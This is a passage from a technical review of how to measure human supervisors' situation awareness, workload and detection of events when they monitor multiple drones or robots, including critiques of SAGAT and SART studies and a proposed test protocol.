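SART, a self-rating questionnaire, is easy to administer, works outside a simulator and doesn't interrupt the task. But a supervisor who never noticed that drone 3 had left its search pattern has no reason to give a low rating. *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, found that tested and self-rated awareness diverge. One direct comparison linked SAGAT to the accuracy of what people knew, and SART to their confidence and their opinion of their own performance. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite that comparison in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, but they used SART because their trials were too short to freeze for SAGAT's questions.

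Their results also show what is wrong with the total. Eighteen people watched for hazards around a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone, and rated each item out of ten. With an ordinary visual display, the average ratings were:

| | Car | Drone | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (3 items) | 4.99 | 4.30 | −2.1 |
| Supply (4 items) | 4.50 | 5.09 | +2.4 |
| Demand (3 items) | 3.90 | 5.76 | −5.6 |
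| SART total | 21.3 | 16.0 | −5.3 |

The last column is calculated from the ratings. Understanding fell, but the total would have dropped by more than three points even if understanding had stayed the same, because participants found the drone task more demanding. A designer who saw only the totals could easily mistake a harder task for a large loss of understanding.

NASA-TLX measures workload directly by asking people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the weighted version, they also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The number of times they chose a scale becomes its weight in the average.

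Wang and colleagues found that SART's demand ratings correlated with NASA-TLX workload in all six of their test conditions, at 0.55 to 0.90. They also cite an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators, in which SART's demand and supply grouped with NASA-TLX's mental demand, time pressure and effort, but understanding did not. Much of the SART total therefore seems to measure workload. A study that uses SART at all should report demand, supply and understanding separately.

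Workload and awareness are worth measuring together because awareness often falls as workload rises. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people inspected a site with unmanned vehicles, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. But neither measure can replace the other, because a supervisor who has missed an event has less to do and may truthfully report a low workload.

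### Why bursts are hard to test

Suppose four events arrive five seconds apart. If the researcher freezes the simulation after the second, the supervisor gets a pause they would not get in a real mission. The third and fourth events then arrive as a separate, shorter burst after the supervisor has had time to think about the first two.

Freezing after the fourth event avoids interrupting the burst, but the first event is then 15 seconds old. Answering four questions on each event, at five seconds per answer, takes another 80 seconds. A wrong answer about the first event could mean that the supervisor never noticed it, or that they noticed it, dealt with it and forgot. In a meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM, Endsley found that SAGAT does not depend too much on memory. This is more reassuring for questions about where things are now than for questions about the order and causes of four similar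 events.

A live question avoids the memory problem but gives the supervisor another event to handle during the burst. In the river log, three live questions of ten seconds each during the burst would lengthen the wait for its last event from four and a half minutes to five. The wording can also give the event away. For example, "Why did drone 3 leave its search pattern?" reveals that the drone left. Asking "Which drones have changed what they were doing in the last half minute?" avoids this problem.

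The simplest remedy is to end the run at the freeze instead of resuming it. This takes more runs, but the freeze can't disturb what the supervisor does afterwards. The researcher can stop some runs after the second event and others after the fourth, and ask about only two events each time, so that supervisors answer while their memory is fresh. Some freezes should come in quiet periods, or supervisors will learn that a freeze means something has just happened. Other runs should have no questions. If supervisors respond to events faster in those runs, the questions are changing the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure.

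### Whether awareness scores predict performance

A designer who raises awareness scores usually hopes that supervisors will also perform better. Researchers disagree about how far that hope is justified.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM drew on 243 studies and found that both methods predict performance equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. SAGAT was more sensitive to differences, such as those between two displays or between novices and experts, scoring 94% for sensitivity compared with 64% for SPAM.

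Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that Endsley's averages included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. They went back to 38 of her papers and used all 241 correlations reported in detail. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 222 of the 241 correlations were below Endsley's average.

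She had also counted a paper as fully supporting a method if at least one of its correlations was significant. A typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. Even if the true correlation is 0.29, each of the three has only a 41% chance of being significant. The chance that at least one will be is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 79%.

The more correlations a paper reports, the better the method looks. According to Bakdash and colleagues, the sensitivity scores have the same weakness, so a score of 94% does not mean that SAGAT detects 94% of real differences. They also criticise the evidence on whether the questions disturb the task, because Endsley treated a non-significant difference as no difference. A study with a couple of dozen participants can easily fail to detect a real disturbance.

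Endsley justified the selection by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. This is reasonable, since knowing how much battery drone 3 has left may not help anyone recognise a person in the water. But researchers have to decide which knowledge is relevant before they see the results, because if they choose it by statistical significance, no result can count against the theory.

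The critique is also limited, because it reanalysed one set of papers without searching for others and kept some with faulty statistics to make the comparison fair. Fourteen of the papers also mentioned 139 further results in total without giving figures, mostly because the results weren't significant, so even 0.29 may be too high.

Bakdash and co-authors (2021) then systematically reviewed 678 correlations between awareness and performance, from 77 papers that used ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance, compared with 21% for Endsley's correlation of 0.46. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*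 (2026), also found a moderate positive association.

The average correlation between awareness and performance is thus probably nearer 0.3 than 0.5, and it varies too much between studies to be a good guide to any particular system. Awareness can still matter to supervisors of autonomous systems when the correlation is weak. When drones work properly, the mission goes well whether or not the supervisor understands it. The supervisor's understanding affects the result only when a drone makes a mistake, so a test without such mistakes will tend to find little connection. Designers should measure performance as well as awareness, and state in advance which awareness questions should predict which results.

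### Detection and response times

Detection and response times are easy to collect because the software already logs them. The researcher needs to know what counts as a response and when each event actually began, which a script or simulator can supply.

Average response time can mislead when some supervisors miss an event, because those supervisors have no response time to include. Suppose ten supervisors use display A and nine notice a failing battery, after 12 seconds on average. With display B, only five of ten notice it, after six seconds on average. B looks twice as good by average response time. Measuring the share of supervisors who respond before a deadline avoids this problem. If the deadline is 20 seconds and all these responses meet it, A scores 90% and B 50%.

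Response times are closest to a measure of perception, because a prompt response doesn't require understanding.

### Where the supervisor looks

Eye tracking can show some of what happens before a response. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) describes an experiment in which five military helicopter pilots in a simulator assigned tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. Occasionally, a text on the right-hand screen told them to look at a particular drone. The researchers replayed the eye-tracking record at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to reach the drone after leaving the text. They expected that a pilot who knew where the drone was would look straight at it, and one who didn't would have to search.

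| Drones | Responses | Median time (s) | Mean time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Shillig and colleagues conclude that awareness appeared to decline with more than two drones, well below the five to seven they had expected pilots to keep track of. The evidence for this is weak. No difference between any two team sizes was statistically significant, and the median with four drones was almost the same as with two. The 59 responses came from only five people. The number of drones also grew during the session, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue, and the researchers suspect that a few very slow responses with two drones came from too little training.

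Timing began when the pilot's eyes left the text, so any pause beforehand to remember where the drone was didn't count. The test also covered only location, so it didn't measure whether a pilot who looked straight at a drone knew what it was doing.

The gaze paths are more informative than the times. When pilots knew where a drone was, their eyes jumped close to it almost immediately. When they were less sure, they often looked first at another drone, frequently one they had just dealt with, before correcting themselves. In one case, a pilot's gaze passed three wrong places before reaching the right drone, all within half a second. A designer could use these mix-ups to find drones whose names or icons are too similar.

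### Signals from the body

Researchers have also tried to estimate awareness from brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance, which can be recorded continuously without asking the supervisor questions. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the most comprehensive earlier review, which screened 1,178 records and kept 25 studies. In those studies, eye movements were the signal most reliably associated with direct measures such as SAGAT. Brain recordings were promising, but the studies were few and used different methods. Heart rate and skin conductance responded to workload and stress, but the evidence that they indicate awareness in particular was mixed.

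Only a minority of the studies compared the signals with an established awareness test, and some had fewer than 20 participants. Heart rate also changes slowly, so it is unlikely to distinguish two events five seconds apart. For now, these signals could help a researcher choose which moments of a recording to examine, but they can't replace questions.

### Asking supervisors why they looked

An eye tracker records that the supervisor looked away from robot 1 just before it dropped something, but not why. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) built a tool that lets supervisors explain their own shifts of attention afterwards. They tested it on 12 people with no special experience, who each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots, with three camera views per robot.

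The software picks out gaze shifts, where the person looked from one view to another and stayed on each for at least a tenth of a second. It replays the shifts one at a time, with the gaze drawn on the screen and the robots' actions on a timeline below. For each shift, the person states why they left the first view and why they went to the second, whether they chose to look or something caught their eye, and how clearly they remember the shift. A language model then groups these explanations into patterns and suggests explanations for further shifts. The person can accept, change or reject each suggestion.

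Participants looked at the other robot more often than chance would predict when it was handling objects, and less often when it was driving or idle. They agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention when they watched the same kind of scene, but much less when the scenes differed. If professional supervisors behave the same way, a robot doing delicate but unimportant work could draw their attention away from one with a real problem.

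The explanations are uncertain. Participants already knew how each clip ended when they explained it, and one couldn't tell whether the replay had helped them remember or, in their words, "makes me fake remember". The language model's suggestions could make this worse by offering a plausible reason to someone who has forgotten the real one, and Zhou and colleagues didn't systematically check whether the suggestions were accurate. They also asked participants to talk aloud while watching, which may have changed where participants looked, and they didn't test what participants understood about the robots. Attune is therefore useful for finding out why a supervisor might have missed an event, after a test such as SAGAT has shown that they missed it.

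### Scoring two events

The choice of score can decide which display wins. Suppose that two drones change behaviour almost together and the researcher asks four questions about each: what happened, which drone it was, why it happened and what the drone will do next. Ten supervisors use display A and another ten use display B. The results are invented:

| Correct answers | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
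| All four on both events | 2 people | 5 people |
| All four on one event; only "what" and "which" on the other | 8 people | 0 |
| All four on one event; none on the other | 0 | 3 people |
| None | 0 | 2 people |
| **Noticed at least one event** | 100% | 80% |
| **Understood both events** | 20% | 50% |
| **Mean score out of 8** | 6.4 | 5.2 |

We count an event as noticed if the supervisor answers "what" and "which" correctly, and as understood if all four answers are correct. Display A does better on noticing and on the mean score, but display B does clearly better on understanding both events.

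Separating the questions explains the difference. With display A, supervisors noticed all 20 events (ten people, two events each) but could give the reason and next step for only 12. With display B, they noticed 13 and understood all 13. A is probably better if the supervisor has time to open a drone's details after noticing a change. B is better on this evidence if both events may need a decision within seconds, although it would be a serious concern that two supervisors noticed neither event.

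"Noticed at least one" is the weakest of the three scores for studying bursts, because a supervisor can get full marks while missing every event after the first. It is also the easiest to get by guessing. With four options per question, 44% of people who guess would get "what happened" right for at least one of the two events, or 12% if they also had to name the right drone. Hardly anyone would guess all eight answers correctly.

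Researchers have to base the answer key on the scenario script, not on the drones' reports. If drone 1 wrongly reports mist, they should ask both "Why did drone 1 slow down?" and "Is there mist at drone 1?" Otherwise, a supervisor who believes every false report will get a perfect score.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new display really raises the share of people who understand both events from 48% to 64%, the difference between the two designs in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone study. By convention, the test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. It should also have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, if there is none. These two choices give a multiplier of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, and the number of people in each group is roughly

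7.85 × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.64 × 0.36) / (0.64 − 0.48)² = 147.

A slightly more exact formula gives 150 people per group, or 300 in all. With 16 per group, roughly what the drone study had for each video, a real improvement of this size would reach significance only about one time in seven. With 30 per group, the test would have 80% power only if the new display raised the share from 48% to about 82%. Detecting an improvement half as large, eight percentage points, with the same power would require about 610 people per group.

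Few organisations have 300 trained supervisors to spare, so each one has to face several bursts. Ten bursts from one person are worth less than one burst from each of ten people, because someone who copes well with the first will probably cope well with the rest. The usual correction multiplies the number of observations by

1 + (bursts per person − 1) × correlation between one person's results.

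If each supervisor sees ten bursts, and assuming a correlation of 0.3, which a pilot study can check, the factor is 3.7. The test then needs 555 bursts, or 56 people, per group. If every supervisor uses both displays, with half starting on each, the number needed usually falls further because each person's results on one display are compared with their own results on the other.

### A test protocol

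The following protocol is for deciding whether a display is good enough for supervisors to use with real drones. The figures are examples to adapt.

1. Set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. It might be that supervisors understand every event that needs a decision, before its deadline, in more than 80% of bursts at the busiest expected rate. Chance matters here too. If 20 supervisors face one burst each, all 20 have to succeed before the researcher can be reasonably confident that the true share is above 80%. If 100 do, 87 have to succeed.

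2. Use the people who will do the job, or others with the same training. Train them on single events until they answer all four questions correctly nine times out of ten. Otherwise a poor result may only show that they hadn't learned the display.

3. Script bursts of four events at several rates, for instance with 60, 30 and 10 seconds between events, and vary the order of the rates between supervisors. Keep the number of drones the same so that only the rate changes. Add one long burst copied from a real log, since coping with four events doesn't prove that anyone can cope with 13.

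4. Put the bursts into a realistic mission, with quiet periods of different lengths, radio calls and a goal to achieve. A supervisor who is only waiting for the next burst will do better than one who is working.

5. Make a few reports false, perhaps one in 12, and make sure that the supervisor could detect each one from a camera picture or another reading. Supervisors become suspicious after the first, so report how many detected that one separately. Set a separate pass mark for false reports, or good results on true ones will hide the failures.

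6. End some runs with a freeze and questions on two events, and let others continue without questions. In every run, log what the supervisor opened, when the supervisor responded and whether the response was right. Ask for NASA-TLX ratings at the end of each rate.

7. Report the results for each rate separately, including the share of supervisors who understood every event the researcher asked about. Count missed events and unanswered questions as failures.

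Suppose supervisors pass when events are 30 seconds apart but fail when they are 10 seconds apart. Events in the river log's burst averaged 37.5 seconds apart, so the display might just be good enough for that search. The supervisors' result on the long burst would have to confirm that.

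## How understanding fails when events come close together

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang ran a less strict test in their drone study, comparing missions in which one drone changed its behaviour with missions in which two did. Viewers understood less when there were two events. The study is less clear about why, but laboratory experiments on attention help to explain it.

### One event compared with two

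The missions were recordings of simulated searches in DroneResponse, a system that shows a map on one side of the screen and each drone's status and video on the other. The researchers first showed recordings of an early version to 26 students. When several events occurred together, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The researchers then redesigned the display so that a short label beside each drone named the event and the drone's response. A larger box with pictures and flight details appeared only in some missions.

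Two of the five missions contained the same pair of reports. One drone wrongly reported mist, and another correctly reported a person. One group of viewers saw only the short labels, and another group saw the boxes as well. The crowd workers' results were:

| Mission | Reports | Viewers who followed every drone's action | Mission status judged correctly | Median workload | "Too fast" comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
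| Sighting of a person | One, false | 87.5% | 23% | 66 | 1 |
| Mist | One, true | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5 | 2 |
| Mist and sighting, labels only | Two, mist false | 64% | 39.5% | 86 | 5 |
| Mist and sighting, labels and boxes | Two, mist false | 48% | 32% | 84.5 | 7 |
| Mechanical failure and change of route | Two, both true | 70% | 49% | 74 | 7 |

For the third column, the researchers judged whether each viewer's written description of the mission showed that the viewer knew what the drones had done and why. The fourth column is the average score on multiple-choice questions about what triggered the drones' decisions, how their speed and height changed, and whether they acted reasonably.

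Nineteen of the 22 comments that things happened too fast came from the missions with two events. Experienced viewers had the same trouble, and one of them had time to read the details for only one drone. Viewers also checked the drones' reports less thoroughly. In the missions with one event, just over 80% looked at the drone's video to check its report, or mentioned wanting to. In the missions with mist and a sighting, most viewers looked at one reporting drone's video, but only about 20% looked at both.

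Viewers got about four details right on average, whether there were one or two events. If four is a real limit, two events have to share the attention that a single event would get. The average may also just reflect which questions were easy.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

False reports alone can't explain why fewer viewers followed everything in the three missions with two events. Two of those missions contained a false report, but the share of viewers who followed everything also fell when all the reports were true, from 100% with one event to 70% with two. When one report was false, it fell from 87.5% with one event to 64% or 48% with two, depending on the display.

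Part of the fall would be expected even if the two events did not interfere with each other. If a viewer has an 87.5% chance of following any one event, and following one has no effect on following the other, the chance of following both is 0.875², or 77%. The 64% for labels alone is lower, but with roughly 16 viewers per mission the difference is about two people. For labels and boxes, the 48% is four or five people short of the expected number. This is some evidence that two events interfere with each other, and most of it comes from the more crowded display.

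The scores are also less precise than they look. The researchers followed the principles of SAGAT, but they froze the video after a drone had explained its behaviour rather than at an unpredictable moment. They also relied partly on free descriptions, so a viewer who noticed the second drone but didn't write about it could have counted as unaware. They discarded 31 of 109 people's answers as vague or irrelevant. If some of those people wrote vaguely because they had lost track of the mission, the true level of awareness was lower. Only 25% of the viewers who saw the boxes recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, which doesn't fit with the reported 48% who understood both drones' actions.

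Viewers could only watch, while a real supervisor can open a larger picture or tell a drone to wait, but must also make decisions and answer radio calls. A real supervisor's awareness could therefore be better or worse than the viewers'. Experience may help, since six of the seven experienced viewers followed both drones when they saw only labels. However, the researchers had recruited these seven from their own contacts and showed them all five missions.

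The study gives good reason to expect an untrained viewer to have trouble when two drones report at once. But the researchers didn't vary the time between events, so the study doesn't give a maximum event rate or show whether 20 seconds between reports would be enough.

### Signs of each failure

A supervisor can lose track of a burst of events in several ways, and logs, eye tracking or the supervisor's answers to questions often show which one occurred. Designers need to know which it was because, for example, a longer gap between alerts won't help a supervisor who confuses two drones with similar icons.

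| Failure | Sign | What else could cause the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| The second event waits | The supervisor handles both events correctly, but the second one late | The supervisor judged the second event less urgent |
| Attention fixes on one robot | Full answers about one robot and none about another; clicks and gaze stay on one panel | The other robot's event never reached the screen |
| A change goes unseen | The supervisor describes an earlier state as the present one | The supervisor saw the change and forgot it |
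| The supervisor credits an event to the wrong robot | "What" is right and "which" is wrong; a command to one robot, soon cancelled and sent to another | A slip of the mouse |
| The supervisor accepts a false report | Approval as quick for false reports as for true ones, often without opening the video | The video was too poor to reveal the error |

### The second event waits

People who have to respond to two things in quick succession respond more slowly to the second. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period, or dual-task delay. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which divides each task into perceiving something, choosing a response and carrying it out. According to this account, people can choose only one response at a time, so they can't choose the second until they have chosen the first.

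For example, suppose that choosing each response takes 300 milliseconds and that both signals take equally long to perceive. If the second signal comes 100 milliseconds after the first, its choice has to wait 200 milliseconds:

delay = time to choose the first response − gap between the signals.

The second response is no longer delayed once the gap between events reaches 300 milliseconds. A rival theory holds that people work on both choices at once but more slowly, which should slow the first response too.

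*Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment* (Abbas-Zadeh, Hossein-Zadeh and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) tested both theories on 20 people. Participants steered a simulated car into the next lane between two rows of cones and pressed a key to show whether a picture was of a face or a scene. The cones and the picture appeared between 30 and 600 milliseconds apart. Participants were slower at both tasks than when they did only one, and a short gap slowed the response to the picture even when the picture came first. Abbas-Zadeh and colleagues concluded that people make both decisions at once, but more slowly, and that there is also a bottleneck. When participants couldn't predict which task would come first, they sometimes responded to the second one first, so a supervisor's first response may not be to the event that arrived first.

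This delay is too short to explain most of what happens in a control room. Asuako, Stojan and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking*, report that it stops shrinking once the signals are about 400 milliseconds apart, so it won't affect an event that comes five seconds after another. That second event waits because the supervisor is still reading about the first drone, checking its video and deciding what to do. If that takes 30 seconds, the second event waits 25.

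Some aftereffects last longer. In earlier experiments that Asuako and colleagues describe, extra tasks affected drivers' braking for up to 11.5 seconds. One explanation is that the goals and rules of the previous task stay active and interfere with the next. If so, a mixture of tasks should be harder than the same task repeated. Asuako and colleagues had 43 people drive in a simulator while they typed three-digit numbers or argued for or against something, such as electric cars. An extra task came every 21 seconds on average. Participants drove about equally well whether the tasks were mixed or came in blocks of one kind. At least at that pace, a supervisor might not find a mixture of battery and weather reports harder than a run of battery reports.

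A second event can also be lost entirely. In what psychologists call the attentional blink, people recognise a second item but fail to store it in working memory because they are still taking in the first. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, compares this to a revolving door, in which the next person has to wait for the next opening. *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* notes that people report the second item less accurately, as well as later, if something else quickly replaces it on the screen. These experiments use gaps of a fraction of a second, but a similar problem could occur over longer gaps. A supervisor can read a drone's label late if it stays on the screen, but may never read it if the next label replaces it.

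### Attention fixes on one robot

Almost every crowd worker in the missions with mist and a sighting followed at least one event, but which one they followed differed by display. With short labels, 88% fully understood the sighting, while 87% were aware of the mist with the boxes.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that viewers gave priority to what mattered most to them. This fits the experienced viewers' results with the labels, where all seven confirmed from the video that there was a person but most missed the false report of mist. It fits the crowd workers less well, because a person in trouble surely matters more than mist, yet with the boxes they noticed the mist instead. Something about the boxes may have drawn their attention, but we can't tell from this study because each display was used with a different recording and a different group of viewers.

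One crowd worker read the report of mist and looked at the map to make sure that two drones wouldn't collide, but never checked whether there was any mist. Preventing a collision was a sensible priority, but when events come in a burst, such a priority can let a false report go undetected even when the supervisor makes no obvious mistake.

Concentrating on one robot is often right, because a supervisor who kept switching between four drones would get little done. It becomes a mistake when the supervisor stays with one problem after something more urgent has come up. The crew of the DC-8 near Portland made this mistake when they kept working on the landing gear as their fuel ran out. The clearest sign of it in a log is an urgent event left unattended while the supervisor keeps returning to a robot whose problem is already solved or could safely wait.

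### Changes nobody sees

People usually notice a change because its movement draws their attention. If they blink, look elsewhere or see a flash at the same moment, they have to compare what they see now with their memory of what was there before, and they remember much less than they think. Psychologists call the resulting failure to notice changes change blindness. In the standard demonstration, a photograph and an altered copy alternate with a brief blank between them. People can search for many seconds before they see that an aircraft's engine is missing from one version, but they see it almost at once when there is no blank.

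A burst of events and alerts creates the same conditions. For example, an alert from drone 1 draws the supervisor's eyes to one side of the screen just as drone 3 turns away on the other. Afterwards, drone 3 is in a different place, but nothing on the map is flashing to show that it moved.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people notice an unannounced change. In two experiments with 34 people in all, participants watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 drones in four colours, then named the colour of the one drone that had vanished partway through. For a given number of drones, participants were less accurate when the previous clip had shown eight fewer drones than when it had shown the same number, and more accurate when it had shown eight more. Differences of two or four drones had no clear effect.

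A sudden increase in what people have to watch may make changes harder to notice, separately from any effect of the total number of drones. The evidence is modest, since Hunt and colleagues report averages with standard errors but no significance tests. They point out that software could flag a missing drone automatically, but they used the vanishing drone to measure how much people could keep track of.

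### Events credited to the wrong robot

In DroneResponse, each drone has its own colour, and the supervisor has to match the colour on the map to a panel on the other side of the screen. Several viewers complained about having to look back and forth, and one spent the mission trying to match the colours on the left to those on the right.

People can make such errors even without moving their eyes. When experimenters show several coloured shapes for a fraction of a second, people sometimes report the colour of one with the shape of another. Likewise, after events involving two drones, a hurried supervisor might remember the orange drone's low battery as the purple drone's. The helicopter pilots in Shillig and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment often looked first at a drone they had just dealt with, which suggests that recent events make some mix-ups more likely than others.

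Acting on the wrong robot during a burst of events makes the situation worse. If the supervisor sends the purple drone home, the orange drone still has a low battery, and now the purple drone has also left its search area. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang didn't count these errors separately, so their study can't show how often two events close together lead a supervisor to act on the wrong robot.

### False reports go unchecked

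In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Crowd workers judged the mission's status correctly only 23% of the time, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced viewers also believed there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute these results to automation bias.

The gap between 23% and 62.5% probably overstates it, because a viewer who wrongly believed there was a person would get several related questions wrong, such as what had triggered the drone's decision and whether it was right to follow. The object was also hard to identify. Ten comments from this mission were about difficulty recognising things in the video, compared with one from the mist mission. 81% of the viewers said they had looked at the video or had wanted to, so at least some of them seem to have tried to check the report,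 failed to tell what they were looking at, and then believed the drone.

That can be a reasonable choice. Suppose that 95% of a drone's sightings are real, and that a quick look at the video gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not somebody is there. The supervisor looks quickly and sees nobody. The chance that the sighting is nevertheless real is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%.

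If a quick look contradicts the drone, the supervisor would usually be right to believe the drone. If a careful look that is right 99% of the time contradicts it, the chance that the drone is right falls to 16%, and the supervisor should overrule it. These figures are invented, but they show why time pressure and automation bias go together. In a burst of events, the supervisor often has time only for the quick look, which is too unreliable to justify overruling a drone that is usually right.

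In the missions with two events, a simpler, plausible explanation is that most viewers had not checked one of the two reports. Only about a fifth of the viewers looked at both videos.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang go further and conclude that the drones' explanations made automation bias worse. Their design can't show this, because the display explained the drones' behaviour in every mission. They would have needed a group who saw the same false sighting without an explanation. The claim is still consistent with other research they cite, in which explanations increased people's trust in an automated system whether or not the system was right.

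### Changing how often events come

Few experiments have changed the event rate directly. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, did so with an extended version of a NASA test that imitates the supervision of a remotely piloted aircraft. Participants reset lights and gauges that went out of range, while also steering, managing fuel and answering radio calls. If they didn't correct a signal within 15 seconds, it counted as a failure. Ten people worked without any adaptive help:

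| Out-of-range signals per minute | Corrected in time | Average time to correct | Missed per minute (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 4.3 s | 0.3 |
| 5 | 79% | 5.4 s | 1.1 |
| 20 | 60% | 6.3 s | 8 |

Participants did best at the middle rate. At 20 signals a minute, they responded more slowly and missed more signals. At one signal a minute, they responded fastest to the signals they noticed but missed nearly a third of them all.

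The table can't give a limit for drone supervision, because Heard and colleagues changed the other tasks at the same time. In the busiest condition, participants also had to steer by hand and deal with at least two failed fuel pumps and eight radio calls each minute. They had to walk between four screens and could see at most two at once, so they may have missed some signals because they were facing the other way. The test also measured only responses, not understanding.

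Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured awareness with SAGAT in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*. Participants operated a simulated armoured vehicle for about 15 minutes at a time, searching for targets and firing at them. They also monitored speed, oil pressure and fuel, and pressed a key whenever a reading became abnormal.

| Abnormal readings | SAGAT score | SART score | Hit rate | Average time to destroy a target |
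|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 70.5 | 19.9 | 78% | 19.5 s |
| One every 5 minutes | 81.25 | 17.8 | 88% | 34.3 s |
| None | 76 | 18.55 | 96% | 16.6 s |

Pei and colleagues conclude that awareness falls as abnormal readings become more frequent. Their SAGAT scores only partly support this. Scores were lower with one abnormal reading a minute than with one every five minutes, but they were also lower with no abnormal readings than with a few. Ratings on the SART questionnaire were highest when abnormal readings were most frequent, so someone who used only that questionnaire would conclude that frequent abnormal readings improved awareness.

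None of these differences is well established. Pei and colleagues report no significance test for the SAGAT scores. They found no significant difference in hit rate, and the published values correspond to only four degrees of freedom, which would mean three observations per condition. Even the highest frequency was only one abnormal reading a minute, each needing one key press, which is much slower than a burst of events.

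The strongest evidence that a supervisor can watch many drones comes from trained pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots as they supervised simulated deliveries in two one-hour sessions. An average of about 27 to 31 drones were in the air in the first session, and 76 in the second. The pilots answered 93% of the awareness questions correctly in the first session and 96% in the second. Their workload, estimated from body sensors, didn't differ significantly between sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. A computer model of the same task had predicted overload in both sessions.

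These results are too weak to debunk the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, although Adams and colleagues write that they do. Only six pilots took part, and all of them had the larger number of drones in their second session, after an hour's practice. The result still makes sense, because the drones flew their deliveries without help. The pilots' main decision was whether to pause operations, and the researchers planned only three unusual situations for each session: an encounter with one crewed aircraft, later encounters with two that usually appeared several minutes apart, and a change in the weather. More than doubling the number of drones did not increase the number of these events.

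In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, by contrast, participants planned flights and gave individual drones new tasks. They managed three drones fairly easily but had more difficulty with more than six, mainly because the drones' tasks affected one another. Three drones form three pairs that can interfere with each other, and six form 15. The number of drones therefore matters most when each extra drone creates more events for the supervisor.

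Events also differ in difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' hazard experiment, up to three vehicles approached within fractions of a second of one another. Participants rated their awareness lower when watching the drone than when watching the car, although the maximum number of hazards was the same. Hazards could approach the car from eight positions on the ground and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. A limit on events per minute that suits ground robots may therefore be too high for drones.

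### When events are rare

Supervisors also miss events when hardly any occur. In a typical vigilance experiment, people watch for rare signals for half an hour or more and detect fewer of them as time goes on. Watching for that long is tiring, and people stop expecting a signal after a long time without one.

The term "event rate" in vigilance research can mislead designers, because an event is anything the person inspects, including harmless items, and the events that matter are called signals. If a factory inspector looks at 600 bottles an hour and three are cracked, the event rate is 600 an hour and the signal rate is three an hour. People generally detect a smaller share of the signals when the harmless items come faster.

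Suppose the supervisor of a drone search glances at each of four video feeds every ten seconds. That makes 1,440 inspections an hour, perhaps to find two changes that matter. The event rate is low if an event is a change that matters, as supervisors use the term, but high if it is an inspection, as vigilance researchers use it. A vigilance study's recommendation to lower the event rate is therefore a recommendation for fewer inspections. It doesn't imply that supervisors would stay more alert if there were fewer real problems.

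The Wing pilots show that competent supervisors can miss an important change even in a quiet hour. Near the end of each session, the researchers replaced the weather report with one that should have made the pilots pause operations. The pilots knew roughly when a new report was due, but no alert announced it. In the example that Adams and colleagues reproduce, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, but apart from the time stamp, only two digits in the report changed, from 16012KT to 17022KT. More than two minutes after the change, four of the six pilots in the first session had not paused operations, and after nearly six minutes, three still hadn't.

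Change blindness would explain the pilots' lapse about as well as boredom, so boredom may not be the main reason. The pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of nearby aircraft, and the weather appeared as plain text on the other screen, not in their usual weather tools. In the second session, when they had already seen such a change, most of them answered correctly.

The overall score of 93% doesn't show this failure, because most of the questions were easy. The researchers asked six times which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and four of those times they accepted any aircraft on the screen as correct. The other questions asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or its operation in the next few minutes, and outside the weather test the right answer was always no. A pilot who named any aircraft and always answered no would have got at least 14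 of the 18 questions right, or 78%. In the first session, the six pilots gave five correct answers out of 12 to the two weather test questions that depended on noticing the change.

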